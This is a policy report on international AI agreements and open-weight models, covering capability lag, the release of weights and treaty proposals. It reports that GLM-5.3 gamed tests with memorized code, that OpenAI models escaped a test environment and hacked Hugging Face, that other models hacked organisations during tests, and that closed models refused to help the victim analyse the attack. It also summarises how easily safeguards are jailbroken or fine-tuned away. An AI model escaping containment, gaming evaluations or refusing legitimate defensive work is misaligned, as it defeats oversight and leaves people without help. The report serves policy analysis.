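# State-led international agreements on AI and the problem of open-weight models

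## Open-weight models, states and non-state actors

In state-led agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), governments negotiate rules for powerful AI systems and commit to keeping them. Proposals range from treaties with inspectors to shared technical standards and regular talks between two governments. An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and use. Such models are awkward for agreements between governments because those who download them are mostly companies, researchers and hobbyists, and can include criminals and armed groups, in almost every country.

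### How a model is made and what its developer can release

A large AI model is a network of simple processing units with billions of connections between them. The strengths of these connections are called weights. They start out random, so the model at first produces nonsense. In pre-training, the first stage, the developer feeds the network an enormous body of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the network makes an error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

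Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant. The developer therefore trains it further on chosen examples, or rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, until it follows instructions and refuses some requests. Further training of an existing model is called fine-tuning. It needs much less computing power than pre-training, and anyone who has the weights can do it, including someone who wants to undo the refusals.

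The finished weights are files. A product such as ChatGPT combines one or more models with other software, including a chat window, web access and often a filter that blocks dangerous questions or answers. The filter is not part of the weights, so a person who downloads only the weights does not get it.

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls. Customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can log or refuse requests, ban customers, and fix a fault for everyone at once. Access to closed models varies. Some have no outside users, some are reachable only through one app, and others accept requests from customers' own programs. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 without giving them the weights.

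When a developer releases a model's weights, it gives up control over the copies people download. Users of Meta's Llama 4 or of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, can run the model on their own computers, study it and change it. A website can delete its copy, which will put off many casual users, but copies on other people's disks remain, and the developer cannot recall them or make anyone install a correction.

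Open-source AI is a stricter standard than open weights, although politicians and journalists often use the phrase for any model with downloadable weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer need not publish data that it has no right to share, but must describe it. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit American laboratory, follows this approach by publishing its training data and snapshots of its models from partway through training as well as the final weights. Such openness is rare. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index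 Report 2026* (2026), four came with open-source training code and 80 with no training code.

For an agreement between states, a model's weights matter more than the other parts of a release, such as the licence and training data. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that a licence can forbid a use without preventing it, citing the allegation that people working for the Chinese military used Meta's models although the licence ruled out military purposes. Missing training data makes a model harder to reproduce or audit, but does little to stop anyone from running or altering it.

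Many people want more open release, for reasons that have little to do with arms control. A university or small company that could never pay for a training run can build on someone else's model. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes several such cases, including AI4Bharat, a programme at an Indian university that publishes translation models for Indian languages poorly served by large companies. Governments also like the independence. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main public library of open models, describes states adapting them to local data and law on domestic hardware, with less reliance on foreign cloud companies.

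The dispute over open-weight models is less polarized than it used to be. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), a group from AI companies, universities and civil society, agreed that open and closed models both have a legitimate place and that some future models might warrant more restrictive release. They could not agree on which models should be restricted or who should decide.

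### Agreements among states, and the alternative

In a state-led framework, governments negotiate, make the decisions and take on the obligations. Such a framework needs only two states. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of their own missiles, and each sent inspectors to watch the other do it.

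A multilateral agreement is a state-led agreement among three or more countries. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, nearly every country has promised to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Private companies made most of those chemicals but did not sign the protocol. Each government signed and then dealt with the manufacturers on its own territory. A country that stays out of an agreement is called a non-party state and has no duties under it.

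In multistakeholder frameworks, companies, technical bodies and civil society help make the rules. A familiar example is ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California that coordinates the internet's domain name system, including endings such as .com. Businesses, engineers and user groups help write its policies, and governments mostly take part through an advisory committee.

Governments have four main reasons for wanting some agreement on AI. The first is cyberattack, since a model that can find and exploit software flaws can be used against a power grid or a bank in another country. The second is biological weapons, because a model could supply expertise that an attacker lacks. Özcan and colleagues describe a broad expert consensus that future models will probably give significant help in both areas to motivated people of average skill. The third is loss of control, meaning AI systems that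 act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and that nobody can reliably stop. The fourth is military. A government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive lead may act rashly, and automated weapons or command systems could escalate a crisis faster than officials can follow it.

These dangers all cross borders, which is the usual argument for a treaty, but they differ in who could cause them. Military instability is mainly a problem between states, while non-state actors may be able to carry out a cyberattack without a state's help.

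### Five groups of non-state actors

A non-state actor is any person or body that is not a government. The term covers both Google and an individual with a gaming computer, so it needs to be subdivided. Non-state actors can be grouped by activity into those who train models from scratch, those who modify them, those who host and distribute them, those who rent out computing power, and those who only use the results. These five groups overlap, and Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models, belongs to all of them.

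Open source only modestly increases the number of developers who train models from scratch. Of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's count, 87 came from industry and one from academia alone. American developers produced 50 and Chinese developers 30. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 of the more important open language models and attributes them to two dozen organisations, 13 of them Chinese.

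Even fewer developers are at the top of the range. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, a threshold used in European law. That count is now old, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. But because one company can make many models, the number of developers that matter here is in the dozens, and an official could name most of them.

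A developer with open weights must still pay for any new training run, but can use a short cut called distillation, which trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who got highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot by itself produce a model better than the best existing one, and it also works on the answers of closed models.

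Modifiers are the group that open weights created, at least in its present form. They fine-tune a model for legal drafting or for a neglected language, merge it with another, or quantise it, storing the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. According to figures quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face listed 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models in August 2026, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's own count for Qwen is above 300,000.

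These figures count published models, not the people who modify them. One community account, Unsloth, was the third-largest source on Hugging Face's list, and about half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads. Companies that fine-tune a model for themselves and publish nothing don't appear in any statistic. Tens of thousands of active modifiers seems a reasonable guess. Their influence is easier to see, since Hugging Face attributes 39% of downloads in 2025 to models from independent or unaffiliated developers, up from 17% before 2022.

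Hosting is concentrated for now, with perhaps a handful of sites that matter much. Hugging Face carries more than two million public models. GitHub, which mainly stores code, and the Chinese site ModelScope are other channels, and Lambert and Brand warn that figures from Hugging Face alone miss real traffic elsewhere. Open release increases the number of possible hosts, because everyone with a copy can put it online again and has most reason to do so when a large site takes it down.

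Companies that rent out computing power are another group of actors. A small model runs on a laptop, but a large one needs specialised chips, which many developers and users rent by the hour. A few very large cloud companies dominate, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and there may be some hundreds of smaller firms worldwide. In Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China 15%. This is a better indication of each country's share than the number of data centres. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany and 449 in China, but these counts don't account for the centres' size or how many hold AI chips.

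The owners of AI chips are also not always their users, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks the two groups separately. Open release lets a cloud company with no research laboratory offer its customers a strong model soon after someone else publishes it, though it does not increase the supply of chips.

Everyone else only uses models. This group is by far the largest and the hardest to count. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen in six months, according to Fortune, whereas Lambert and Brand found 942 million in total up to March 2026. Alibaba presumably includes more kinds of model and more download channels. Neither figure is a count of people. In Lambert and Brand's data, any request for a model's files is a download, so an automatic test that fetches the same model every night is counted every time,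 while a bank that copies it once for all its staff is counted once.

Among open-weight models whose size is listed, those with fewer than a billion parameters (roughly, weights) account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion for only about 1%, according to theCUBE Research. The smallest models are mostly used for simple tasks such as search and document sorting. So although millions of people use open models in some form, far fewer run one close to the frontier, the highest general capability of the time.

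Closed services already reach huge numbers of people, so open-weight models change how users are supervised more than how many there are. Someone with a private copy of a model has no provider who could notice an alarming request or close the account.

A state that joins an international agreement can pass laws for the developers, hosts and cloud companies on its territory, and it knows who most of them are. It does not know who has a copy of a model on a private computer. It also has no authority over copies in states outside the agreement, and an agreement that comes into force after a model's release is too late to recall the copies already downloaded. Regulating a few dozen developers is so different from regulating several million users that governments may well be able to bind one group through an agreement but not the other.

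## The argument that open release defeats an agreement among states

A government can sign a treaty for itself, but not for everyone who has already downloaded a model. The argument that open release defeats agreements among states starts from this fact and has five premises:

1. Open-weight models reach dangerous capability soon after closed models do.
2. Nobody can recall released weights, and users can remove the safeguards in them.
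3. A treaty binds states, and states cannot police every holder of a copy.
4. States cannot control the inputs to AI, chiefly chips, well enough to make up for this.
5. At least one state with capable developers will allow release.

If all five are true, an agreement among states alone cannot contain a dangerous capability.

The argument needs premises 4 and 5 because governments could otherwise get around the problem of individual holders in two ways. They could restrict the chips that a strong model needs, so that a copy would be of little use, or they could prevent the release. Premise 1 matters because if open models were ten years behind, banks and hospitals could repair the weaknesses that the best closed models find long before criminals had the same tools. The conclusion is only that an agreement would fail to contain a capability. Such an agreement could still delay the capability's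 spread by a year or make misuse rarer, and a government might think that worth having.

### How far open models are behind

Testers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tasks and checking when a closed model first reached the open model's score. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a similar Epoch index for cyber skills alone.

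The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a Chinese open-weight model from that June. CAISI's analysts used the record of which model solved which task to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability on the same scale. An extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance would then succeed about 91% of the time. CAISI tested the American closed models with their external filters off to compare what the models can do rather than what their developers permit.

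The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has so far published an estimate of how far open-weight models lag the frontier for cyberattack only. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems for a data analyst with little security training to problems for experts with ten years' experience. It also tested the models on simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers, and an attacker needs 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

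| Tester and date | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
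| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from its two kinds of test. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag in cyber capabilities seems to have shrunk.

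The estimates for general ability differ by a factor of two, and the choice of tests probably accounts for much of that. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public and by eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. CAISI's scores fit this pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, they scored 42% and 78%. An official who relied only on public scores would underestimate the lag.

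### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appeared to close most of the gap between open-weight and closed models. Moonshot offered it as a service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, K3 scored 57 on a widely used index of general ability, about three points below the strongest closed model.

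Kimi K3 did much worse in the official cyber tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether the model could write exploits, which are programs that turn a flaw into an attack, for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The most serious exploits let an attacker run any code they choose on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the leading closed models averaged 20. On the benchmark's score, which includes credit for partial progress, K3 got 32% and GLM-5.2 got 24%.

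K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts, while the most capable closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. The two institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help, once someone directs it and gives it a way in. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and its designers had planted a route through it. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similarly mixed results. K3 was much more reliable than earlier open models in long attacks but solved nothing in the security company's hardest set.

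The gap in exploit writing narrowed quickly. On 25 August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic researchers ran the Chrome benchmark, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had restricted in April because of its hacking ability, produced 56. The closed models in the July tests did so much better that the two set-ups clearly differ, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing models within the same test. By this measure, an open model came close to a restricted closed one in under five months.

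Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in how dangerous open ones look. But *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) also cites CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Irregular agreed that it had seen no stronger open model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios and refused none. In a separate test of finding planted flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 used code memorized from training in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Some of its apparent skill at finding flaws was therefore memorization, which Irregular had also seen in closed models.

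On some tasks, open-weight models may not lag behind closed ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that in a November trial by the firm A Security, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in a set of web applications and beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The trial included no Anthropic models, and every model worked inside A Security's own attack software, which may suit some models better than others.

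Closed models have also improved again. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a hardened simulated network in every completed run, although the network had no planted route. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists large caveats, including the absence of human defenders and a router fault that made the job easier. If the lag stays at around half a year, an open-weight model could do the same by about mid-2027. AISI warned in July that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open models would reproduce the latest jumps, but GLM-5.3 has since partly reproduced them.

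Open models may keep up with closed ones partly through distillation, which means training on a closed model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 this way on Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot had already denied such accusations, and ComplexDiscovery mentions researchers who doubted there had been enough time to do it. If distillation does explain part of the pace, closed developers could lengthen open models' lag by detecting and blocking it.

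So premise 1 holds for cyberattack, where "soon" means roughly four to eight months. Governments usually need far longer than that to negotiate and ratify a treaty, but it is enough time for some defensive work. Fasano and colleagues say that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before comparable open models arrived.

The premise is largely unproven for biological weapons. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it scored how readily and in how much detail the model answered, not whether the answers were correct.

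### Recall and removable safeguards

The first half of premise 2, that nobody can recall released weights, is about as certain as anything in the debate. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates it by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that it released later that year and that people now download more than three million times a month.

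The other half, about safeguards, needs more care. Anyone who runs the weights privately can avoid external filters, so the only remaining safeguards are the refusals that the developer trained into the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests from CAISI, and common wording tricks did little to get around its refusals. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building exploits step by step with no stated malicious intent. GLM-5.3 seems even easier to misuse. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on the protected versions of Claude.

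Those tests did not change the model's weights. Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose, such as customer service, can weaken them. Losing safeguards does not necessarily make a model less useful. According to Kumari, Anthropic made a copy of GLM-5.3 less likely to refuse requests and found that it still performed most of its normal tasks.

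Most users don't need to remove a model's guardrails themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of versions on Hugging Face with the guardrails deliberately removed, including hundreds made from gpt-oss. Researchers are working on training methods that make models resist tampering. Critics say these methods either damage useful abilities or fail against a determined user, and Casper and colleagues think they can at most make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently laborious.

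Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, because the model never learns it and so has no hidden ability for a user to uncover. Casper and colleagues review several studies in which filtering significantly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats. In one of them, the filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training did, but it also removed many harmless documents. A different study found that one form of filtering made no useful difference to gpt-oss. So far, filtering has lasted best when it removes an entire field of science or engineering, and it has done much less for a niche topic or a general trait such as a tendency to refuse.

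That makes premise 2 weaker for biology than for cyberattack. A model can be excellent at programming with little knowledge of virology. It is much harder to see how a developer could remove the ability to attack software while keeping the ability to find and fix flaws, and Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. Filtering also depends entirely on the developer, who has to do it before an expensive training run and may not discover a mistake until the run ends. A treaty could sensibly require filtering, but this would not affect models that have already been released.

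### Misuse so far

There is much less evidence of harm by non-state actors than of capability. The clearest case is synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it. They also cite language models fine-tuned for malicious tasks.

Few cyberattacks using open models have been documented. In GuidePoint Security's *China's new open source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, its consultant Jason Baker says that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. But as of June, before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs researchers had found weren't very good. Misuse of open models is also harder to observe than misuse of closed ones, because no provider sees the requests, so the small number of known cases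 is only weak evidence that misuse is rare.

In July, closed OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, so keeping weights private evidently doesn't guarantee control. Hugging Face then used an open model in its defence, because the leading closed models could not recognise it as the victim and refused to process the evidence. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) identifies the open model as GLM-5.2 and points out that an American ban on Chinese models would have prevented the company from using it.

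How far this generalises is disputed. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Papadatos seems right about hospitals, but slow repair would be a problem for them whether the attacker's model was open or closed.

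### Objections

Only a few dozen organisations train models anywhere near the frontier, so the releases that matter will come from a short list of known companies. One of them, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai alone decided whether the rest of the world got the model until it published the weights, three days before its own deadline.

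Özcan and colleagues complain that developers make this decision alone and without a shared standard. Before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. The small number of developers doesn't undermine premises 1 and 2, but it makes premise 3 less important. Governments would not need to police everyone who holds the weights if they could police every company capable of a dangerous release. They would have to succeed with every such company, however, because one release would be enough to defeat the agreement.

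Another objection is that someone who has the weights may not be able to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up about 1.56 terabytes. Just loading them would fill the memory of a dozen Nvidia H200s, which are chips made for data centres, and a hobbyist does not own that many.

This obstacle is real but temporary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes its August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. Z.ai has released GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of its latest model, and the blogger jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that almost anyone with some savings can run it day and night. People can also rent computing power. AISI put the cost of a full attempt on The Last Ones at about $46 with GLM-5.2, against $85 with comparable closed models. Renters again have a provider that might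 notice something wrong, but it is one of many hosting companies and not the developer.

Skill is also becoming less of a barrier. Anthropic's testers gave GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into a working exploit. According to Kumari, this took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 studied fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users, and worked out how to attack versions of the browser without them. It succeeded against six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Specialists ran these tests, and they know which target to choose and when the model has gone wrong. A beginner may need several weeks to do what took a specialist 20 minutes, or may be unable to do it at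 all.

The most serious objection concerns marginal risk, the danger an open release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, other open models and web search. A group led by Rishi Bommasani at Stanford argued in 2023 that this was the right test and that the evidence of added danger was limited. The argument was sound, but the models were much weaker then. A model can now work for eight hours to turn a description of a flaw into an attack, while a search engine can only find the description.

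Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns the idea of marginal risk into a simple mathematical model. Suppose that a developer keeps its weights private. Other actors will eventually get something equivalent by building it, stealing it or waiting for another company's release. If an actor succeeds at a steady rate λ per year, the chance that it still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). Open release gives it the capability at once, so the expected gain from release at time *t* is

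gain = q × e^(−λt),

where q is the usefulness of the capability to that actor.

Commey's starting values are λ = 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and λ = 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, release would have added 39% of the capability's full value for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. A low-skilled opportunist with no other route to the capability has a λ near zero and would gain almost 100%. On these figures, keeping weights private holds back low-skilled opportunists the most, ordinary defenders less, and sophisticated attackers the least.

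The rates are assumptions, and Commey finds that each of four policies, from tight control to nearly unrestricted release, comes out best for some choice of numbers. The model does show that the answer depends on whom a government is worried about. Restricting open weights does little for a treaty meant to keep dangerous models from rival armies, but it might do a lot for one meant to keep them from malicious individuals using rented servers, provided those individuals have the skill to use the models.

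Nobody has measured the uplift from open weights well. The cyber tests described above mostly measured what a model can do by itself, and AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. A proper study would give some beginners an open model, others a protected closed model and others only a search engine, then compare what each group achieved. Until researchers do this with current models, claims that the uplift is large or small are mostly guesses.

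The marginal test also has a weakness when every developer applies it separately. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. The next developer can compare its model with gpt-oss, and the one after that can compare its model with the next release. The total increase in danger may be large even if each release adds only a little.

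### One release and ten thousand downloaders

Moonshot held the only authorised copy of Kimi K3's weights until it released them on 27 July 2026. Anyone who wanted to prevent the release had only one company to persuade, and the Chinese government had authority over that company. The British and American institutes published their assessment on 23 July, before the release, but they could only inform the public.

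Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people and organisations then download the model, 7,000 of them in countries that later join an agreement and 3,000 elsewhere. The agreement requires its members to have the copies deleted. Even if 99% of the downloaders in member countries obey, 70 copies remain there, along with all 3,000 outside. Any one of those holders can put the files online again. If every country joined and 99% of holders obeyed, 100 copies would still remain. Banks and universities would comply with deletion orders because they obey the law, but their copies were not the ones causing concern.

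Suppose that 10,000 people download the model and one in a thousand, or ten people, wants to attack somebody. Perhaps seven of them can't run a model of this size and don't know how to rent the machines. Two use it to write better fraudulent emails, which many other models would have done for them. The tenth is competent and already has a stolen password for a small company's network. The model completed a full attack once in ten tries under easy conditions, and this person can keep it trying all night. The agreement has done nothing to stop the one attacker who matters, although better security at the company might have helped.

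For K3, the expected damage is probably modest, and a government could reasonably decide that the benefits to the other 9,990 downloaders outweigh it. The balance looks worse for GLM-5.3, which writes exploits that K3 could not. If an open-weight model had the abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra, the tenth downloader might be able to enter a well-protected network. Even with the same number of copies and the same legal reach, an agreement that could safely leave out K3 might fail badly a year later because open-weight models had become more capable.

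The case also shows that an agreement would have to act before a model is released. Requiring China to have K3 tested before publication would have involved one company and one set of files, whereas a rule that began on 28 July would have had to cover ten thousand holders, most of them unknown. Supporters of a treaty can therefore accept premises 1 and 2, at least for cyberattack, and reply that governments should control release. Whether this reply works depends on the three premises still to be tested: that states cannot police those who hold copies, that controlling chips cannot make up for this, and that at least one capable state will allow release whatever the others do.

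## Proposals for agreements between states and what they say about open models

The main proposals for agreements on advanced AI range from common standards to a worldwide halt on the most powerful systems. Few mention open-weight models, but most would affect them anyway, because a rule on testing or training applies to a developer whether or not it later publishes the weights. The effect on open-weight models depends largely on whether the rule applies before a release or only afterwards.

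| Design | Who takes part | What sets off the duties | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common standards and incident reports | Willing governments and companies | A new frontier model or a serious incident | Outside experts | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | About 20 governments and the European Commission | Deployment of a model, or a capability threshold | Independent evaluators, later perhaps an international body | None |
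| Threshold treaty | Member states | A training run above a set amount of compute | A network of AI safety institutes | An order to pause development |
| Inspection agency | Member states | Routine visits and suspicious data | The agency's own inspectors | Left to the member states |
| US-China restraint | Two states | Work at the frontier | Auditors, and probably each other | The other side stops holding back |
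| Halt on superintelligence | A coalition that includes the US and China | Large training runs, large chip clusters and banned research | Coalition inspectors and intelligence services | From sanctions to the destruction of hardware |

### Common standards and incident reports

Under the least demanding agreements, governments and companies test models in similar ways and warn each other when something goes wrong. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* describes an early version from May 2024, in which 27 governments and the European Union promised to work out thresholds at which a model would be too risky to use without safeguards.

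The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 is more detailed. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists its first signatories as the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and four civil society groups. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan, probably because Japan took part in the meeting where the others signed.

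According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the developers promised to publish the abilities and known risks of their advanced models, let qualified outsiders test them, and set up ways to shut them down. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on liability for large-scale damage, including damage in other countries. Everyone who signed will also work on a common method of testing models for loss of control and for help with cyberattacks or nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They will put the non-sensitive results in a public repository.

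As ABC Color reports them, these commitments do not distinguish between open and closed models, but some are harder to apply to open ones. Mistral AI, a French signatory that publishes the weights of many of its models, can let experts test a model before release, as OpenAI can, but it can shut down only the copies on its own servers. Providers also cannot see how people use private copies, so a shared record of incident reports would probably undercount incidents involving open models. Officials who relied on it might then think these models safer than they are.

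The public repository could be more useful if its results were in a standard format. Governments could then compare every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of January 2026, as well as with the last release.

Nobody can enforce the declaration. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text, but that voluntary promises had not worked before and would not work without regulators to follow them up. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have not signed either, so the pledge does not cover the developers of the strongest open models. Three days later Britain and Norway promised closer cooperation on testing,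 but the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the text "does not create rights or obligations".

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had launched a broader appeal on 21 September 2026. Its full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

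1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

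Reports differ on the number of signatories because they count different things. The Finnish page lists 22 leaders. Two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission, so the Call began with 20 countries, the figure given in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government published a version a day later with 21 countries plus the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, or the later count may include Finland twice. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

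The text does not mention open-weight models, possibly because the events that prompted it all involved models held by their developers. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and later admissions by Anthropic and Meta that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests.

The first request would still matter a great deal for open models, provided that "deployment" includes publishing the weights. Otherwise, a developer might argue that it had only published files and that the people who downloaded them had deployed the model. The Call also does not specify what should happen if a model does badly in its tests. A company could publish alarming test results, release the weights immediately afterwards and still comply fully with the Call.

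The third request could also help governments prepare for open models. A closed model will usually cross a threshold before an open one does, so an institution that convened governments at that point would give them several months' warning of an open model with the same ability. If it had existed when AISI announced its results for the two Astra models, member states could have met that week to decide which systems to repair first and which open-weight developers to talk to. The warning would be useful even if the institution had no power to stop a release.

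The institution is still only an idea. Hindustan Times (2026) stresses that the Call creates no agency, sets no thresholds and binds nobody, though the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has welcomed it. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, also welcomed such appeals but said the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions. President Trump, however, told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*.

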